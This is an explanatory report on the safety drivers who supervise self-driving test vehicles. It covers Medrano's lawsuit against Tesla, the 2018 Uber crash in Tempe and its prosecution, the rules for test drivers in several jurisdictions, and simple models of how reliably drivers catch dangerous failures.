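At 2:05 a.m. on 30 March 2025, an operator telephoned Medrano after a collision. He says he took the call while asleep, laughed, gave her unsafe guidance and later remembered none of it. She stayed at the scene for an hour, and an allegedly drunk person approached her there. Medrano says that when he raised the matter with human resources, a representative told him to set his phone to "Do Not Disturb" during testing shifts if he didn't want interruptions.

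Accounts of the collision differ. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing* reports that the test vehicle hit a member of the public, while Independent en Español reports only an accident with another motorist. None of the reports mentions a delayed takeover by the operator, and Medrano's complaint about that night concerns what happened after the crash.

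The reports also differ on who worked 60 to 80 hours a week. Electrek says it was the test drivers, but Independent en Español and SlashGear say it was Medrano. The difference matters a lot for road safety, because an exhausted test driver may brake too late, while an exhausted manager gives bad advice by phone. The latter two outlets are probably right, because Medrano's own exhaustion is central to the complaint.

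Tesla dismissed Medrano on 1 May 2025. He says the director blamed him for failing to delegate, but he told The Independent that he had nobody to delegate to. He also says Tesla promoted one of his subordinates into his job and then brought in two more team leads from Dallas to help. If true, this supports his claim that the work was too much for one person, but it doesn't show that Tesla dismissed him for complaining about it. The company could have decided both that he was performing badly and that Houston needed more managers.

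He is asking for reinstatement, back pay, a stock award that Tesla cancelled, and compensation for distress. Tesla did not respond to requests for comment from Independent en Español or Electrek. Electrek cautions that the claims are unproven, come from one side and may look different once Tesla answers them in court. SlashGear reported that the court scheduled an initial pre-trial conference for 19 November 2026. Such a conference usually sets the timetable and does not decide whether the allegations are true.

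### Checking a promise of early takeover

A company can answer claims like these by announcing that its drivers may take over whenever they have a doubt and will never be penalized for it. Outsiders could check what the company tells its drivers by reading training manuals and written instructions. How it treats them afterwards is harder to check, because a company can tell drivers to take over early and still rank them by automated miles.

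Disapproval may also be too informal to appear in written policies or disciplinary records. P23 told Chu and colleagues that he kept his guesses about faults to himself until he was certain, because he wasn't an engineer and might be wrong. P11 avoided asking a manager about simple problems for fear of seeming incompetent. Neither was talking about takeovers, but a driver who fears looking foolish in a meeting may well have the same fear after braking for a shadow.

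P19 described an instruction to take over promptly. This account is more convincing than a press release because it came from a driver in an anonymous interview, but it is only one person's, and P19 did not say what happened to drivers who took over needlessly.

Published totals do little to show how readily drivers take over. Waymo reports that more than 99.9% of disengagements had no simulated contact, but that figure includes routine disengagements, so it would be high whether drivers took over at the slightest doubt or waited as long as they dared when there was real danger. Waymo's report that a test driver in Mountain View took control out of caution describes only one driver on one occasion.

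The timing of takeovers would be more informative. In the stationary obstacle example, drivers who act at the first doubt should often brake before the system normally would, while drivers told to see what the car does should mostly brake after that point. A regulator could collect a few hundred similar scenes from a company's logs and count how many takeovers came before that point and how many came after. It would need to know when the system normally brakes, but it would not have to rely on the company's simulation of what might have happened.

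The comparison would also have to include scenes in which nobody took over. If a driver waits and the car brakes correctly, there is no takeover to count, so the regulator would miss most cases of waiting if it looked only at takeovers.

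## The Tempe death of 2018 and who is held responsible

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. It was the first recorded pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down and turned the steering wheel only 0.02 seconds before the impact. Nothing suggests she was waiting to see what the system would do, so the crash isn't an example of the conflict over takeover timing. But Uber had designed the system to leave emergencies like this one to the safety driver, and Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged.

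### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 SUV to which Uber had added its own sensors and software. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, and the system had been driving for about 19 minutes. Herzberg, 49, was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the following timeline, drawn from the car's data and in-car video.

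| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle; the car is doing 44 mph |
| 5.2 s | The system reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 s | It reclassifies her as a vehicle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the lane to the car's left |
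| 3.8 to 2.7 s | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | The system classifies her as a bicycle, and again predicts travel along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 s | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; steering round her is no longer possible, and it holds back braking for one second |
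| About 1 s | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 s | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | Vasquez turns the wheel, which switches off the system; the car is doing 39 mph |
| 0.7 s after impact | Vasquez brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It based its predictions partly on an object's earlier positions, which it discarded every time the object's classification changed. It therefore repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no history, although she was walking steadily across the road. The software also predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It could have predicted from her speed that she would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

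Uber knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. Their training included motorised dummies that moved into the road. However, Uber had not designed its software to account for these pedestrians. Leaving this hazard to trained drivers could be a reasonable way to test a prototype, but only if they are watching the road.

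### How the system handled emergencies

Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that increased by more than 5 m/s² each second. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The driver could take over during that second. Uber chose this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

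If the system could still avoid the collision after that second without exceeding its limits, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It would not brake hard to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

According to the investigators' preliminary report of May 2018, emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving, to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour, and the system was not designed to alert the driver. The final report corrects both points. The system could brake fairly hard in some emergencies, and it did sound an alert in this one, though far too late to be useful. The final report also puts the first detection at 5.6 seconds before impact instead of about six, and the start of the emergency at 1.2 seconds instead of 1.3.

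The one-second delay looks like the worst of Uber's choices, but removing it alone would have changed little. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. It needed 27 metres to stop at 7 m/s². If the system had started braking at once, but had let the braking build up only as fast as its limit allowed, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the higher limit of 20 m/s² each second, which Uber adopted after the crash, the impact would have been at about 23 mph. (These are rough calculations from the logged speeds.)

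An alert at the start of the delay would probably have come too late as well. Dixit and colleagues found that Google's test drivers in California took an average of 0.83 seconds to respond to an alert. A driver that quick would have had less than 0.4 seconds left to brake.

Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning might have helped more, but Uber had set it and Volvo's automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

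In a simulation that Volvo ran for the investigation, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. With the same reaction time of 0.83 seconds, a driver would have had about 1.7 seconds left, enough to stop with full braking. A driver who braked at only 5 m/s² would still have hit Herzberg, at about 19 mph.

Volvo also simulated its automatic braking with no response from the driver, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had a stake in the result and assumed that the car's sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the scene on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

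Uber relied on the driver to make up for these gaps. According to the NTSB, the company expected her to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent, and not because of a system error or a misclassified object. That is a high threshold for taking over, and the driver had no indication that the system was suppressing its own braking. Uber's drivers also took over in calmer situations, as shown by an icon on the car's tablet for recording non-hazardous takeovers.

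### One driver, rarely checked

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people. The driver watched the road while a colleague in the passenger seat followed the system on a laptop and noted unusual events. Uber then fitted a tablet that made it easier to record events, and gave both jobs to the driver. The company said this let it put more cars on the road. Some employees reportedly warned managers that drivers would find it harder to stay alert alone.

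Vasquez had started her training as the second person in a two-person crew and switched to the single-operator role in October. The NTSB found that the tablet simplified the work, but that the switch to one operator still gave the driver more to do and occasional reasons to look away from the road. The driver also no longer had a colleague in the car who might have spotted a hazard or reminded her to watch for one.

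Uber could watch its drivers through cameras inside its cars, but it told investigators that managers' random checks of the video were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 drivers who had broken its ban on phones. Using a phone while operating a car was supposed to mean dismissal, but the company dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. Uber had never reprimanded her, and in the last quarter of 2017 it gave her a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

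The Tempe site had 254 drivers and 16 supervisors, or about one supervisor for every 16 drivers. This is close to the one-to-15 ratio that Javier Medrano calls a safety baseline in his lawsuit against Tesla. Uber's experience suggests that such a ratio does little good if the supervisors don't look at the video.

### What Vasquez was doing

Vasquez had placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console before the drive, and an account belonging to her streamed a television programme from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59 p.m., a minute after the crash. Tempe police found that she looked down 166 times in the last 21 minutes 48 seconds, for a total of 6 minutes 47 seconds, or 31% of the time. The NTSB found that she looked towards the bottom of the console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes in which the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the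 car later hit Herzberg.

She gave investigators a different account, saying that her personal phone was in her purse, her company phone was on the passenger seat, and she was attending to the tablet just before the crash. She also told them that Herzberg came out of nowhere, according to court records cited in FOX 29's *Driver in deadly Tempe Uber crash pleads guilty to endangerment*.

The evidence against her account of the tablet is strong. Video shows her taking a phone from a backpack and putting it at the bottom of the console, below the tablet, about 15 minutes before she set off. The tablet's data show she last touched it more than 19 minutes before the crash, and it displayed nothing afterwards that needed a response. A streaming record can't prove that she was watching, and the phone was out of the camera's view. But the direction of her gaze matched the phone's position, and police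 reported that she appeared to smirk or laugh at various points while looking down.

The safety driver's claim that Herzberg appeared from nowhere makes more sense if the driver had only just looked up. Police video from the car's forward camera seemed to support the claim at first, because Herzberg emerges from darkness about two seconds before impact. Tempe's police chief said in the days after the crash that it would have been difficult to avoid, but her department later concluded that it was "entirely avoidable".

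Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that people could see much further than the video suggested. In a police test, an officer driving the car spotted a colleague in dark clothes, standing with a bicycle, from 194 metres away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so this distance overstates how far away a driver at normal speed would notice someone.

The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before it hit Herzberg, about 74 metres from the point of impact, with nothing blocking the view. Full braking, which police tests measured at about 9 m/s², would have stopped it in 2.1 seconds. The NTSB therefore calculated that a driver who braked within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped in time.

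This is a cautious estimate, because a braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed. By the formula v²/2a, the car needed about 21 metres to stop, which it covered in roughly the last 1.1 seconds. A driver would have had up to 2.8 seconds after the bend to notice Herzberg, decide and brake fully. That should have been enough for most attentive drivers, but the crashes in the Swedish test-track experiment suggest it would not have been enough for all of them.

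### The probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber contributed by failing to assess safety risks adequately, oversee drivers effectively, or take adequate measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no safety division at the time, and its head of operations also did the work of a safety manager.

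The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing. Tests found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, though the investigators could not tell whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake. Signs on the median prohibited crossing, but its brick pattern looked like a footpath. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

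Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test. When Uber began testing there, the governor's order in force required only that someone inside or outside the car be able to direct it if necessary.

The investigators described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Complacency may explain why streaming a programme seemed safe to her, since she had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. But she began streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply drift as the night went on. She deliberately chose to have a programme playing, even if long experience of uneventful drives had made that choice easier.

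Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, argued in a separate statement that the company had become complacent too. In his view, Uber stopped putting a second person in the car partly because everything was going so well.

### The prosecution

The crash happened in Maricopa County, but the county attorney's office stood aside because it had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, a possible conflict of interest. Prosecutors in neighbouring Yavapai County reviewed the case instead. In March 2019, they announced that they had found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, and returned the question of charges against the driver to Maricopa County.

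Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. On 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that Judge David Garbarino accepted the agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to ABC15, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

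Because the safety driver pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide how far Uber's choices reduced her responsibility. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and the company's failures as contributing factors, but these findings do not settle that question either, because the agency looks for causes and does not assign fault or legal liability.

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. In May 2018, it closed the Tempe operation and laid off Vasquez, whom it had already suspended. It resumed road tests in Pittsburgh that December, at much lower speeds and with two people in each car.

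### When drivers pay for the system's mistakes

A safety driver can also be punished without having been distracted. Under Chinese traffic law, a self-driving car could not be held responsible for a violation, so police penalised the safety driver even when the system had caused it. One driver, P8, told Chu and colleagues that the company paid some compensation after a citation but could not restore the deducted licence points. The violation also went on the driver's record, which could make it harder to get other driving work, a serious penalty for people who had mostly earned their living by driving.

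Some of these violations are easier to prevent than others. An attentive driver can brake if the car fails to slow for a red light 50 metres ahead, but if the car suddenly crosses a solid line, the violation may be complete before the driver has moved the wheel. An engineer may be able to stop the car from doing this again, but the driver receives the points. The threat of points gives drivers a reason to take over early, which is probably good for safety, but the company has less reason to fix the software than if it were penalised itself.

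P13 expected to be blamed after a collision whether or not he took over. A company could reduce this problem by judging whether the driver acted reasonably given what was visible at the time, whatever the outcome. Participants said companies reviewed video and system records after accidents, but P13 doubted this would protect him.

Chu and colleagues argue that safety drivers take on risks created earlier in development by people who write the software or build the hardware but don't ride in the car. They suggest this distance may weaken developers' sense of responsibility. The interviews support the claim about risk. P7, who almost hit an obstacle after a faulty remote repair, said he prayed every morning to come home safely. The claim about developers is more speculative, because the researchers interviewed no developers.

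### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, despite having only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her main examples are the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on the operators and pilots.

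The term describes the legal outcome in Tempe well. Uber chose the software, switched off Volvo's emergency braking, removed the second person and rarely checked its drivers, yet only the driver faced charges. Her presence also made these choices easier to justify, because Uber could assume the driver would make up for any weakness in the system.

It describes Vasquez's situation less well. She had a steering wheel, working brakes, a clear view and probably enough time. She had been trained to keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and she knew that Uber prohibited phones. She had more than nominal control because she could have prevented the death by watching the road, so it would be wrong to say that she was blamed merely because she was the nearest human.

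The safety driver did not receive all the blame. Federal investigators also criticised Uber at length, along with Arizona and the federal vehicle safety regulator. Tempe only partly fits Elish's idea, because the criminal law held one person responsible for a failure that several parties had helped to cause, but that person had done something seriously wrong.

A Chinese driver who lost licence points for a sudden mistake by the system would be a closer match, as would one who was blamed for a crash that no takeover could have prevented, as in the situations P3 described. Tempe would have been a clearer test if the driver had been watching the road, trusted the car to slow down and braked half a second too late. That would have been an ordinary human error in a task that Uber had made harder, and prosecuting the driver alone would have been much more difficult to defend.

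### The case for holding a paid supervisor responsible

A company is allowed to test an unfinished system on a public road largely because it promises that a trained person will watch it. Pedestrians have not agreed to take part in the test, and the safety driver is their main protection if the software fails. Someone who accepts that job and then watches television removes that protection without anyone outside the car knowing. The precaution Vasquez neglected was also easy, since she only had to leave her phone in her bag.

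Personal liability may also deter inattention. If only the company were liable for crashes, drivers would have less reason to resist distractions on a dull shift. Driving for a living does not normally excuse inattention, and a lorry driver who uses a phone at the wheel is still responsible even if their employer failed to check on them.

However, the deterrence argument is weaker than it looks. After 73 uneventful trips, a driver may think both a crash and prosecution are unlikely. The possibility that a manager might watch that night's video is a more immediate deterrent. Vasquez looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, so a few minutes of video would have revealed the problem. If she did the same on earlier shifts, Uber could have discovered this before anyone was hurt. Companies can also expect some inattention from anyone who supervises a reliable system for hours,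 and they need to plan for it.

The driver and the company can both be responsible for a crash. It is fair to hold the driver responsible for staying attentive, following the rules and taking over when an attentive person would. The company can be held responsible for failures that such a driver could not have prevented, and for inattention that it could have predicted and checked. By this standard, Vasquez and Uber were both responsible for Herzberg's death, though not necessarily guilty of the same offence. But a driver should not lose licence points when the system commits a violation that no attentive person could have stopped.

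### Rules for test drivers

China, the United Kingdom and California all require someone to supervise when a company tests with a safety driver, but their rules differ on the driver's responsibility.

In China in 2022, when Chu and colleagues did their interviews, every vehicle in public road tests needed human supervision, and the safety driver was held responsible for its traffic violations. The company's own rules governed any division of blame between the driver and the software.

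**United Kingdom.** Safety drivers in trials remain subject to ordinary traffic law and, under the code of practice, should be ready to take control throughout. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat will not be liable for how the car drives while its self-driving feature is engaged, but only if the government has authorised the vehicle as self-driving. A safety driver in a prototype without that authorisation does not get this immunity, even though an untested system is more likely to make a mistake.

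California requires a company to have a permit to test with a driver on board. According to the NTSB's 2019 summary of the state's rules, the driver must have specialised training and must either physically control the vehicle or actively monitor it. The company must first test the vehicle under controlled conditions and must report crashes. Under the state's revised regulations of April 2026, testing with a safety driver is still the first of three stages.

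Vasquez's conduct would have broken California's requirement to monitor the vehicle. It is harder to identify a rule that Uber's most criticised decisions would have broken, because the conditions in that 2019 summary did not require a second person in the car, regular checks of the drivers' video, or a system that brakes hard when it can no longer avoid a collision. California's officials could ask about these things before granting a permit, but Arizona's officials had no application to review.

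## How reliably drivers supervise

Rules that require a safety driver protect the public only if the driver catches dangerous failures in time. How many collisions remain depends on both the system and the driver:

collisions per mile = dangerous failures per mile × share of failures the driver misses

A missed failure here includes one that the driver notices too late. Suppose a system fails dangerously once per 1,000 miles and the driver misses 0.1% of the failures. The result is one collision per million miles. If engineers improve the system until it fails once per 10,000 miles, but the driver now misses 1%, there is still one collision per million miles. (All the figures used with this model are illustrative.)

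Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, use the same multiplication and conclude that a company's case for the safety of its tests must account for both the failures it expects and how well people can supervise a system that fails in those ways.

The most dangerous period may come in the middle of development, as in this example.

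| Stage | Miles per dangerous failure | Share missed | Collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 3% | 3 |
| Late | 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.5 |

The early prototype fails often enough to keep the driver alert. By the middle stage, the software is ten times better, but testing is three times as dangerous because the driver has stopped expecting failures. In the late stage, the driver misses half the failures, but very few occur. A company that relaxed supervision in the middle stage because its software had improved would be doing so when testing is most dangerous.

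The software would have to be 1,000 times more reliable than the early prototype for testing with a sleeping driver to be as safe as testing the prototype with an alert one.

### Why better software can leave harder failures

The share of failures that a driver misses can rise even if the driver stays just as attentive. Suppose that over some distance a system fails 100 times. In 90 cases the car drifts gradually towards the kerb, and in ten it swerves suddenly. The driver catches every drift and half the swerves, missing five failures, or 5%. Engineers then fix 80 of the drifts. Over the same distance the driver still misses five failures, but that is now five out of 20, or 25%. Testing is no safer, because the engineers removed only failures that the driver was already catching.

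Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found a stronger effect in simulation. A neural network drove a car through a virtual city, while a separate program used lidar to detect obstacles and braked in an emergency. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 trips without the braking program. They then replayed the trips with emergency braking enabled for the last two seconds before each crash.

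The table compares the second and fifth versions in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the braking program | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the program prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the program | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second on its own, but 18% more often with the braking program. It also did worse than the second in the other three traffic conditions, though it was safer than the first in all four. Fixing easy failures can't explain a rise in crashes, so the newer network must also have gotten into difficult situations that the older one had avoided.

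Engineers who assumed the program would keep preventing the same share of crashes would have underestimated the fifth version's average crash rate by 39%. Multiplying separate measurements of the system and its supervisor is therefore unsafe unless somebody remeasures the supervisor after each change.

Even the best version of the simulated car crashed about every two to three kilometres without help, which is far worse than anything a company would put on a public road. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen and make no claim about how common it is in real vehicles.

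Unlike their braking program, a person can get bored or learn to trust the network. Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that improving the driving software most likely makes safety drivers less able to intervene when needed. Drivers may follow the traffic less closely and be slower to believe that the car needs help. The paper bases this argument on how people behave with automation and does not measure the effect. Strigini (2021), in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, adds that a driver's effectiveness is harder to assess than that of equipment and is likely to decrease.

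### What a short delay costs

A driver who waits to see what the system will do has less time left if it fails. Suppose a driver's reaction times average 1.0 second and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. If the driver decides to brake 1.93 seconds before the last safe moment, about 0.1% of takeovers come too late. Waiting a quarter of a second longer raises this to about 1.2%, and waiting half a second longer raises it to about 7.6%.

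A quarter of a second is therefore enough to cancel the benefit of making the software ten times more reliable. Real reaction times include more very slow responses than a bell curve predicts, so the first figure would probably be higher and the increase less steep.

Even if an instruction to wait delays the driver by half a second in only one dangerous failure out of ten, the share of dangerous failures the driver misses rises from 0.1% to about 0.85%. The company may see no sign of this for a long time, because the driver still catches more than 99 out of 100.

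### Attention during a shift

Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for rare events *vigilance*. In laboratory tasks, people usually detect fewer of these events as time passes, often within the first half hour. Automation complacency can build up over weeks or months of uneventful driving. A break helps a tired driver, but it doesn't undo this complacency.

As automated vehicles improve, each safety driver soon encounters dangerous failures only rarely. A driver who covers 22,000 miles a year would encounter 22 a year if they happened once every 1,000 miles, and about two a year if they happened once every 10,000. At one failure every 100,000 miles, the driver would encounter one every four and a half years on average.

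Yet 24 of the 26 Chinese drivers found that supervising took more attention than driving by hand, and few said their attention fell, even over long periods. One driver (P22) thought his focus improved during a long drive, and another (P1) said he became more tense the longer he drove.

Chu and colleagues suggest several reasons. The drivers worked on city streets, where something was always happening, and usually drove for no more than an hour at a time. Unlike participants in laboratory studies, they could be hurt or lose their jobs. They were also trained for the work.

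Another likely reason is that their cars often worried them. P14 described a software version with many strange problems that made the drivers feel very unsafe, so they had to pay very close attention. If many of the cars were like this, the interviews don't contradict the research on vigilance, which concerns rare events. The cars would be closer to the early stage in the table, and attention might well decline as they improved, because drivers would have fewer reminders that the cars can fail. Smoother cars are still more pleasant to supervise. P9 felt much better at the end of the day after moving from a company whose car often braked abruptly to one with a smoother car.

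City streets keep a driver busy, but low speeds leave less time to see whether the car will brake before the driver has to act. Monotonous roads give the driver too little to do, and the Waymo test driver who appeared to doze off in 2018 was on a freeway.

The interviews are also better evidence of how hard drivers try than of how well they supervise. P2 called the work "very brain-intensive" and was very tired by the end of the day, but a driver can try hard and still fail to look where it matters, as the Swedish shuttle operators often did. A driver may also forget, or not admit to, a lapse during which nothing happened.

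The Swedish test-track experiment came closer to measuring the share of failures that drivers miss. A third of its participants crashed, which is more than 300 times the 0.1% in the model's early stage. Safety drivers should do much better, but missing even 5% of failures would be disastrous with a prototype that failed once per 1,000 miles.

### Learning a system that keeps changing

Paying attention helps less if the driver doesn't know what to watch for. Chu and colleagues describe three stages in how drivers learned about the system. Before starting work, drivers relied on news and social media, which left some too trusting and others too fearful. P26 found that the real car was nothing like what he had seen on television, and that he couldn't relax and let it drive. P10 was scared even to get into the car at first, but became more comfortable within days. In the second stage, company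 training quickly corrected many of these first impressions. In the third, drivers learned by trial and error in their daily work.

Companies usually paid less attention to drivers' understanding once the drivers were no longer novices. Participants described no official way of checking that understanding over the longer term. Drivers also had no "standard answer" to compare their expectations with.

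Trial and error works well for recurring faults. P15's car had the same problem whenever it approached a certain intersection, so a driver who knew this could be ready. It works badly for rare faults, because the first occurrence may cause a crash.

An update can make this knowledge wrong in two ways. If engineers have fixed the problem at the intersection, a driver who still takes over there prevents them from seeing that the repair works. If the update has introduced a new fault, it may appear where the driver has learned to relax. Zhao and colleagues point out that software can get worse with a particular update even if it improves over time, and that a forecast based on past progress won't show this until the next failure. The same is true of a driver's expectations, which are also based on how the software performed in the past.

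Strigini asks how much a vehicle's long accident-free record proves after an upgrade meant to improve safety. He thinks it would be crazy to treat the vehicle as having no experience, but the record's value as evidence depends on how confident one can be that the upgrade was an improvement. Drivers have little basis for that confidence if, as P22 said, the engineers don't know when a new version might malfunction.

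Drivers can't keep up with software updates by experience alone, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the company updates its software every four weeks and each driver covers 22,000 miles a year, or about 1,700 miles per version. If the system fails dangerously once per 10,000 miles, a driver will see no dangerous failures in about five out of six versions. Together, 100 such drivers would meet about 17 failures per version, but each driver would learn about the failures others met only if someone told them. P11 said that he and his colleagues often discussed common navigation and perception problems, which probably helped.

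Many participants also thought of the system mainly as its visible parts. If the car suddenly stalled, P15 would first check the radar, camera and other sensors. That makes sense if the cause is a dirty lens or a loose connection, but a software update can change how the car responds to cyclists without changing anything the driver can see.

### Crash rates with monitors on board

The crash rate of supervised vehicles depends on both how often the system fails and how often the driver misses the failure. According to Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*, Electrek estimated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers do. The estimate used roughly 800,000 paid miles, which implies about 14 crashes.

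Because 14 crashes is a small sample, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. The rate also depends on which miles are counted. If the cars had driven another 400,000 miles without paying passengers, for example on the way to a pickup, the rate would be one crash per 86,000 miles. A comparison with human drivers has to count the same kinds of crash, on similar roads, for both. Some crashes, such as when another driver hits the car at a red light, don't necessarily mean that the car's system failed.

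These problems might change the size of the gap with human drivers without removing it. More importantly here, the crash rate doesn't measure how often monitors caught dangerous failures. Fourteen crashes could come from a fairly reliable system that failed dangerously 14 times under monitors who missed every failure, or from a terrible system that failed 14,000 times under monitors who missed only 0.1% of the failures. A single figure for the fleet also combines crashes under a monitor's supervision with those that happened with no monitor on board or with a remote operator driving.

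Waymo's cars around Phoenix, nearly all of them supervised, had about one real contact per 340,000 miles. That rate is about a sixth of Electrek's estimate for Tesla, but the roads, reporting rules and periods differed, so the difference doesn't show that Waymo's drivers were six times better at catching failures.

### Takeovers that cause harm

The simple model leaves out takeovers that cause a collision. Waymo's collision with a motorcycle in October 2018 may be an example, but outsiders can't confirm that the takeover made matters worse, because they can't replay the scene with Waymo's software to see what the system would have done.

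The model can include such cases with a second term:

collisions per mile = (failures per mile × share missed) + (takeovers per mile × share that cause a collision)

If a driver takes over once every 100 miles and one takeover in 100,000 causes a collision, takeovers add 0.1 collisions per million miles, compared with one per million miles from missed failures in the early stage. If one takeover in 10,000 causes a collision, takeovers add as many collisions as missed failures do.

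This is a weak general argument for waiting. If a failure would otherwise lead to a collision, taking over reduces the expected number of collisions whenever the chance of failure is greater than the chance that the takeover causes one. With the first of these figures, the threshold is a 0.001% chance of failure, far below the 0.1% used earlier for a cautious driver. The argument is stronger against particular manoeuvres, such as changing lanes without checking or braking hard with a lorry close behind.

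Terrosi and colleagues describe how harmful interventions could become more common as software improves. A system may learn bold manoeuvres that are safe but alarm its supervisor, who then brakes or swerves unnecessarily. They left this out of their simulation, in which the braking program could prevent crashes but not cause them. They also note that other vehicles frequently hit some automated test vehicles from behind after hard braking.

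### Injuries without a collision

A safety driver can also be hurt when there is no collision to prevent. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers from sudden braking and swerving, based on 2024 and 2025 records that TechCrunch obtained from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator. The injuries include whiplash, sprains and back pain. The records cover the 11 injuries at Waymo's contractor Transdev that Mogg describes. Gizmodo reports that some of the incidents involving Waymo vehicles happened in service depots.

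Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that the company's modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026 and causing more injuries. SlashGear reports that the hard braking could happen at almost any speed when the system detected something incorrectly.

Better supervision would do little to prevent these injuries. By the time a driver feels the car brake and moves a foot, the deceleration has already thrown them against the seat belt. Pressing the accelerator to cancel the braking would also be dangerous, because the driver may not yet know whether the obstacle is real. Engineers can make the system brake less readily, as Uber did, but then it may respond too late to a real pedestrian.

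Injuries rose significantly as the companies, particularly Waymo, expanded into new cities and drove more test miles, according to Gizmodo. The increase could reflect more driving, more dangerous driving or both. Calculating an injury rate requires the number of drivers or the hours they worked. For example, Transdev's 11 injuries in 2025 would amount to 2.2 per 100 drivers in a hypothetical workforce of 500 full-time drivers, but 0.55 per 100 in a hypothetical workforce of 2,000. Injury records also omit times when the car braked just as hard but the driver was shaken and not injured.

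### What no public dataset shows

*Safety Drivers for Robocars* acknowledges that testing puts the public at risk and considers how much risk people should tolerate. It compares the test vehicles to teenage novices, who first drive with an adult supervisor. The comparison is useful because society already accepts some risk so that new drivers can learn. But a software fault can affect every car in a fleet at once, whereas a learner's bad habit affects only one car. Comparing the risks would also require knowing how often supervisors fail to catch a mistake.

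No public dataset shows the share of dangerous failures that safety drivers catch in time. The nearest figure comes from Waymo's Phoenix data, in which 14 of the 15 collisions at an angle occurred only in simulation. On a simple reading, the drivers prevented 14 of the 15 and missed one, or about 7%.

That reading is uncertain. With only 15 cases, the missed share could plausibly be anything from well under 1% to about 32%. Some of the collisions were probably other people's fault rather than failures of the system. The count also depends on Waymo's assumptions about what everyone would have done without the takeover.

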